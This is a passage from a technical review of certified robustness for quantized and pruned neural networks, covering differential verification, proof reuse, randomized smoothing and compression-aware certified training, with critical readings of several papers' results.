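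*When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) proves that a margin above 2q at a single point guarantees that the quantized model gives the same output there. For a certificate, q has to bound the shift at every point in the ball. In the pruned network above, the shift at (1, 0) is zero, but using q = 0 for the whole ball would wrongly keep the radius of 0.5. At distance r from (1, 0), the score can shift by as much as r. The original score has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the pruned score is at least 1 − 2r − r, which certifies a radius of one third. This radius is valid but smaller than the true 0.447, because the calculation assumes that the original score falls fastest in the same direction in which pruning lowers the score most.

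Yahyati and colleagues studied how quantization affects algorithmic recourse, which is the smallest feasible change to a person's data that would reverse a model's decision, such as refusing a loan. The changed data lie just across the decision boundary, so their margins tend to be small. On three datasets about income, credit and reoffending, 4-bit quantization changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, but with one standard quantization method, 14.1–17.6% of the recommended changes no longer reversed the decision. Training the quantized model to keep the favourable outcome at those points reduced the failure rate to 5.2–7.4%.

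They also report that no recommendation failed where the margin exceeded twice the logit shift. This follows from the algebra, because they measured the shift at those same points.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

The transfer condition requires a proven value of q. Computing output ranges for both networks and subtracting them gives a very loose bound. For example, if a neuron computes x in the original network and 0.95x after rounding, where x lies between 1 and 3, the two ranges are 1 to 3 and 0.95 to 2.85. Subtracting them allows a difference of up to 2.05, but the actual difference is 0.05x, which is at most 0.15.

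Differential verification avoids this by computing a range for the difference itself. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, two programs from 2020, work this way. If h and h′ are the hidden values of the two networks and W and W′ their weights, the next layer's inputs differ by

W′h′ − Wh = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h.

The term W′(h′ − h) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W′ − W)h adds the error from changing this layer's weights. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The program starts at the input, where both networks receive the same values, and works forward to find a range for each logit's shift over the whole perturbation set. The largest absolute value in these ranges is q. As in ordinary bound propagation, the ranges don't account for cancellations and become looser with every layer.

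### Reusing parts of a proof

A verifier can also check the compressed network afresh, reusing parts of the old proof to save work. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced proof templates for such reuse, at first across many perturbation sets on one network. A template is a region of hidden values that the remaining layers always map to the correct output. In the small network, "both hidden values are at least 0.6" is a template, because it guarantees a score of at least 0.2. For each new perturbation set, the verifier computes bounds only as far as the hidden layer. If these bounds lie inside the template, the proof is complete.

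Ugare, Singh and Misailovic extended templates to compressed networks in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (2022). Compression changes the weights of the later layers, so the verifier has to prove the template again, but it can reuse that proof for many perturbation sets. If rounding changes both output weights of the small network from 1 to 0.9, the same template still guarantees a score of 0.08.

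Reusing proofs can save only a modest amount of time. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* reports that up to 95% of proofs matched a template, but the verifier still has to process the layers before the template and check the match. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) measured the effect on 750,000 queries about ten images of handwritten digits. With interval bounds, an existing strategy matched 28.7% of the queries and made verification 1.02 times as fast. Better-chosen templates matched 92.0% and made it 1.40 times as fast. Careless reuse can slow verification down. These queries all concerned one network, so they don't measure how well templates transfer to a compressed copy.

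*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses another part of a branch-and-bound proof, the list of neurons that the verifier had to split. For the small network at (0, 0) with perturbations of up to 0.4 per coordinate, the verifier computed five bounds. Two were inconclusive and led to splits, and three settled the final cases. If compression changes both output weights from 1 to 1.1, the verifier can start from those three cases and find that the score is at most −0.12 in each. It computes every bound with the new weights, so the proof is sound even if the old splits are a poor choice.

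### Reusing the votes of a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing certifies a vote over noisy copies of the input, and compressing the base classifier can change some of the votes. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, avoid a full recount by measuring how often the two networks disagree. Suppose the original network gives the top class at least a share p of the votes, and the networks disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies. In the worst case every disagreement costs the top class a vote, so its share in the compressed network is at least p − ζ. The compressed classifier then has a certified radius of

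s·Φ⁻¹(p − ζ),

where s is the noise scale. This condition needs no bound on logit changes across a ball. The smoothing theorem derives the whole radius from the vote at the original input, so it is enough to compare the networks on noisy copies of that input.

The cost depends heavily on p. For s = 0.5 and ζ = 1%:

| Proven share of votes, original network | Original radius | Radius after compression |
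|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| 99.99% | 1.86 | 1.16 |

When the original network's votes are nearly unanimous, a 1% disagreement between it and the compressed network could account for a hundred times as many lost votes as the original had. Ugare and colleagues therefore count the compressed network's votes from scratch whenever p is above a chosen threshold.

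For the other inputs, the method saves samples because a proportion near zero takes fewer to estimate than one near a half. Estimating a proportion to within 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true proportion is 5% and 216,900 if it is 50%. The program also stores the random seeds and the original network's predictions, so it only has to run the compressed network. The error rates of the two estimates add up. Ugare and colleagues report certification up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying the compressed network from scratch.

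The estimates of ζ, an upper limit on how often the original and compressed networks disagree, used 1,000 noisy copies of each of 500 images. ζ averaged 0.6 to 0.9% for 8-bit quantization and 0.8 to 1.0% after pruning the smallest 10% of the weights. Part of this is an allowance for sampling error, since even with no disagreements in 1,000 copies, the 95% limit is 0.3%. Stronger compression would reduce the certified radius more. If the networks could disagree on 10% of the copies, the radius for an input whose predicted class gets 90% of the votes would fall from 0.64 to 0.42.

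### Verifying the quantized network itself

If quantization changes only the stored weights, the result is still an ordinary network, and any verifier for real-valued networks can check it. Quantizing the values between layers is harder, because rounding adds jumps to the function the network computes. Suppose a value lies between 0.36 and 0.39 and the network rounds to multiples of 0.25. The ends of the range round to 0.25 and 0.5, so its width grows from 0.03 to 0.25. A range from 0.30 to 0.36 would instead shrink to the single value 0.25. Interval propagation can handle both cases by rounding the two ends. A network with these jumps generally has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the transfer condition can still apply if q includes the jumps.

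One might expect robustness to decline steadily as the number of bits falls. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in 2020 that it need not. A classifier with one input makes the reason clear. It returns "yes" if x is above a threshold of 0.7, and we want the radius at x = 1 after rounding the threshold to a given number of binary places:

| Binary places | Rounded threshold | Radius at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
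| No rounding | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fewer bits allow larger rounding errors, but an error can move the threshold in either direction. With one binary place, this input is safer than in the original, while an input at 0.4 is less safe because its radius drops from 0.3 to 0.1. A certificate at 8 bits therefore does not establish robustness at 6 bits, or even at 10.

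Giacobbe and colleagues verified quantized networks with a solver that models every integer operation exactly. On a handwritten-digit classifier, methods designed for real-valued networks often gave wrong results for the quantized versions. Exact modelling also removes the uncertainty from floating-point rounding, but it takes much more computation than computing interval bounds.

### Whether pruning makes a network more robust

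Several papers claim that pruning improves robustness, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Pruning can tighten a bound, enlarge the true distance to the nearest flip or preserve accuracy, and it can do one of these without the others. The single pruned weight in the small network tightens two bounds and shortens the true distances, all at (1, 0):

| | Original | One weight pruned |
|---|---|---|
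| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, from weight sizes | 2.83 | 2.45 |
| Euclidean radius certified with that bound | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| True Euclidean radius | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Change per coordinate certified by intervals | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| True limit per coordinate | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Anyone who saw only the certificates would conclude that pruning had made the network more robust.

The bound in the top row comes from Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*. They study reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to choose actions that earn reward, and consider an attacker who alters what the policy observes. Their theorem limits the reward the attacker can destroy by a constant times

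∏ₖ min(‖Wₖ‖_F, √(‖Wₖ‖₁·‖Wₖ‖_∞)),

where the product runs over the layers. ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖_∞ are the largest sums of absolute weights in any column and any row. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these, so it can't increase the limit. But the most by which a layer can stretch a vector may still rise. In the small network's first layer it goes from 1.41 to 1.62, because the missing −1 had made the two rows perpendicular. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that a sharper, local version of their bound need not improve under pruning, so their title claims more than the theorem proves.

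The limit is also too large to be informative in the paper's own experiments. They discount future rewards by 1% per step, which makes the constant about 19,800 times the largest reward per step. For the simulated robot Hopper, with the paper's noise and attack settings, the limit on lost reward is about 5,900 times the product above, in units of that largest reward. No attack can reduce the reward by more than 200 such units, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only if the product is below about 0.034. The policy's average action would then change by at most 0.034 per unit of change in the observation, a third of the random noise that the policy adds to its actions, and a robot could hardly balance with so little response to its surroundings.

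Pruning a classifier can also shrink its margin. Deleting the small network's entire second neuron halves the bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it also reduces the score at (1, 0) to zero, so the certified radius there is zero. A network whose weights are all zero is perfectly robust but useless, because it gives the same output for every input.

Pedley and colleagues tested pruned policies for three simulated robots against four kinds of attack. They measured reward under these attacks, which doesn't prove anything about stronger ones. Hopper's robustness improved up to about 40% pruning. HalfCheetah kept its ordinary performance up to about 70%, while Walker2d's robustness rose at first and collapsed beyond 50%. In 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and pruning method, average reward under attack was higher at the best pruning level than without pruning. This comparison is too favourable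 to pruning because the best level was chosen from the same results. They also report the worst training run for each combination as evidence that lucky runs don't explain the gains, but 7 of these 12 scores are below the unpruned baseline. On Walker2d, these worst-run scores range from 0.22 to 1.11 times the baseline across the four pruning methods.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) reach a nearly opposite conclusion in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They study networks that are easy to compress because a few neurons or directions dominate each layer. A layer with 400 directions and a Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F of 1 multiplies lengths by only 0.05 if it stretches every direction equally. If it stretches only four directions, again equally, it multiplies lengths along them by 0.5, and an attacker can aim at those four.

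The two results are compatible because different things are held fixed in each. Deleting 396 of the 400 equal directions leaves the stretch at 0.05 but shrinks the layer's overall size from 1 to 0.1. If further training then restores the size to 1, the stretch rises to 0.5. Pedley and colleagues' theorem covers the deletion but not the training that usually follows it.

Barsbey and colleagues' theorem is also about upper bounds, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove that a network is less robust. In their experiments, though, training for compressibility did lower accuracy under attack in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, even when they also trained on attacked images. They then removed filters, the small pattern detectors of a convolutional network, from two ResNet-18s trained on attacked images, one of which was also trained to be compressible. The compressible network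 never matched the ordinary one's unpruned accuracy, with or without an attack, but it kept much more of its own accuracy as they removed more filters. The researchers suggest combining moderate pruning with quantization or other methods instead of pruning heavily. All these results come from attacks, so they give only upper bounds on certified accuracy.

Zhangheng Li and colleagues measured certified robustness in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022). They found that pruning often raises certified accuracy because it leaves fewer unstable ReLUs for the verifier to handle. They also proposed NRSLoss, a pruning method that favours stable neurons. Higher certified accuracy is useful to someone who needs a proof, but as the table above shows, it can come from the proof becoming easier. Only a complete verifier or a strong attack can determine whether the flips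 have moved further away.

### Training for compression and certificates together

The methods so far start from a finished network. HYDRA, which Sehwag and colleagues published in 2020, instead makes robustness part of the decision about what to prune. It gives each connection a score, adjusts the scores to reduce the loss on attacked inputs, and keeps the connections with the highest scores.

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduces CACTUS, a method that trains a network's weights so that compressed versions stay certifiable. For each batch, CACTUS makes a copy of the network with a randomly chosen share of its weights pruned. It then reduces the average of the two networks' losses using SABR, a certified training method that propagates a small box around an attacked input.

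Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS searches for the most damaging change to the weights within a limit η and trains against that change. If η is at least half the gap between quantization levels, the search region contains the rounded network, so the worst change gives a loss at least as high as rounding does. CACTUS finds this change only approximately, but that doesn't weaken the final certificates, because Xu and Singh run α,β-CROWN on the compressed network.

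They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate. These are the certified accuracies:

| Training or pruning method | No pruning | 50% of weights pruned | 70% of weights pruned | 70% pruned in whole filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 29.1% | 31.3% | 26.3% | – |
| NRSLoss | 30.4% | 30.5% | 30.6% | – |
| SABR | 35.1% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
| CACTUS | 34.8% | 34.7% | 32.5% | 30.4% |

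CACTUS clearly helps when pruning removes whole filters. When it removes individual weights, CACTUS leads SABR by 0.2 points at 50% pruning and 0.7 at 70%, less than the standard deviation of about one point between training runs. Xu and Singh state that CACTUS is best at every pruning level with one exception, but their results contain others. For example, on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1, NRSLoss certifies 97.8% at 50% pruning and CACTUS 97.2%. The HYDRA and NRSLoss figures come from Xu and Singh's reproductions of those methods.

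Quantization produced much larger differences at the same perturbation size. QA-IBP in this table is interval training adapted to 8-bit networks:

| Training | Certified, full precision | Certified, 16-bit | Certified, 8-bit | Clean accuracy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 35.1% | 12.1% | 1.1% | 42.2% |
| QA-IBP | 22.5% | – | 20.8% | 32.6% |
| CACTUS | 32.7% | 31.9% | 28.8% | 49.4% |

SABR's 8-bit network still labels 42.2% of clean images correctly, but hardly any of those predictions have a certificate. A developer who checked only accuracy would see a moderate drop and miss the almost complete loss of certificates.

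SABR's decline on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain by rounding alone. The 16-bit format normally stores a weight to within 0.05% of its value, yet clean accuracy fell by seven points and certified accuracy by 23. On TinyImageNet with a ResNet-18, even 8-bit quantization lowered SABR's certified accuracy only from 18.7% to 16.5%. The CIFAR-10 results may therefore reflect a detail of that network or of the quantization software, and they need to be replicated independently.

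CACTUS trades some certified accuracy at full precision for stability under compression, and η controls the tradeoff. With η = 0.1, certified accuracy is 36.3% at full precision but only 16.7% at 8 bits. With η = 0.25 the figures are 32.7% and 28.8%, and with η = 0.5 they are 28.5% and 27.9%. The network trained for pruning has a certified accuracy of 21.6% after 8-bit quantization, so training for one kind of compression only partly protects against another. CACTUS training took 416 minutes for pruning and 365 for quantization, compared with 296 for SABR.

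In *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, He and Chen (2026) seek robustness to natural changes, such as a broader smile or different weather, rather than small changes to every pixel. Their method, C-SAM, learns which weights to keep while randomly perturbing that selection. It penalizes networks whose predictions vary with these perturbations, or whose probabilities change by more than half the margin when the image changes. It then fixes the selection and fine-tunes the weights it kept.

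The "certified" accuracy in this paper is probabilistic. It is the share of 100 test images that the network labels correctly and for which the CC-Cert method puts the probability of an error at or below 0.1%. CC-Cert estimates its bound from a sample, so rare failures can escape it. The table gives results for ResNet-18 with half its weights pruned and the larger of two sets of extra training images:

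| Method | Faces: accuracy | Faces: certified | Flowers: accuracy | Flowers: certified | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy | CIFAR-10-C: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 83.8% | 71% | 96.7% | 81% | 93.3% | 86% |
| Smallest weights pruned | 82.0% | 66% | 87.9% | 55% | 86.6% | 56% |
| HYDRA | 51.2% | 48% | 77.9% | 64% | 86.4% | 64% |
| C-SAM | 79.1% | 74% | 96.3% | 91% | 92.7% | 82% |

With only 100 images, each certified figure has a standard error of three to five points. C-SAM's lead over the other pruned networks on flowers and CIFAR-10-C is too large to be chance, but its three-point lead over the unpruned network on faces could easily be due to chance. Differences in accuracy also explain some of the gaps. HYDRA's certified accuracy on faces is 26 points below C-SAM's because HYDRA labels far fewer faces correctly. For both networks, the number of images certified is roughly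 94% of the number labelled correctly.
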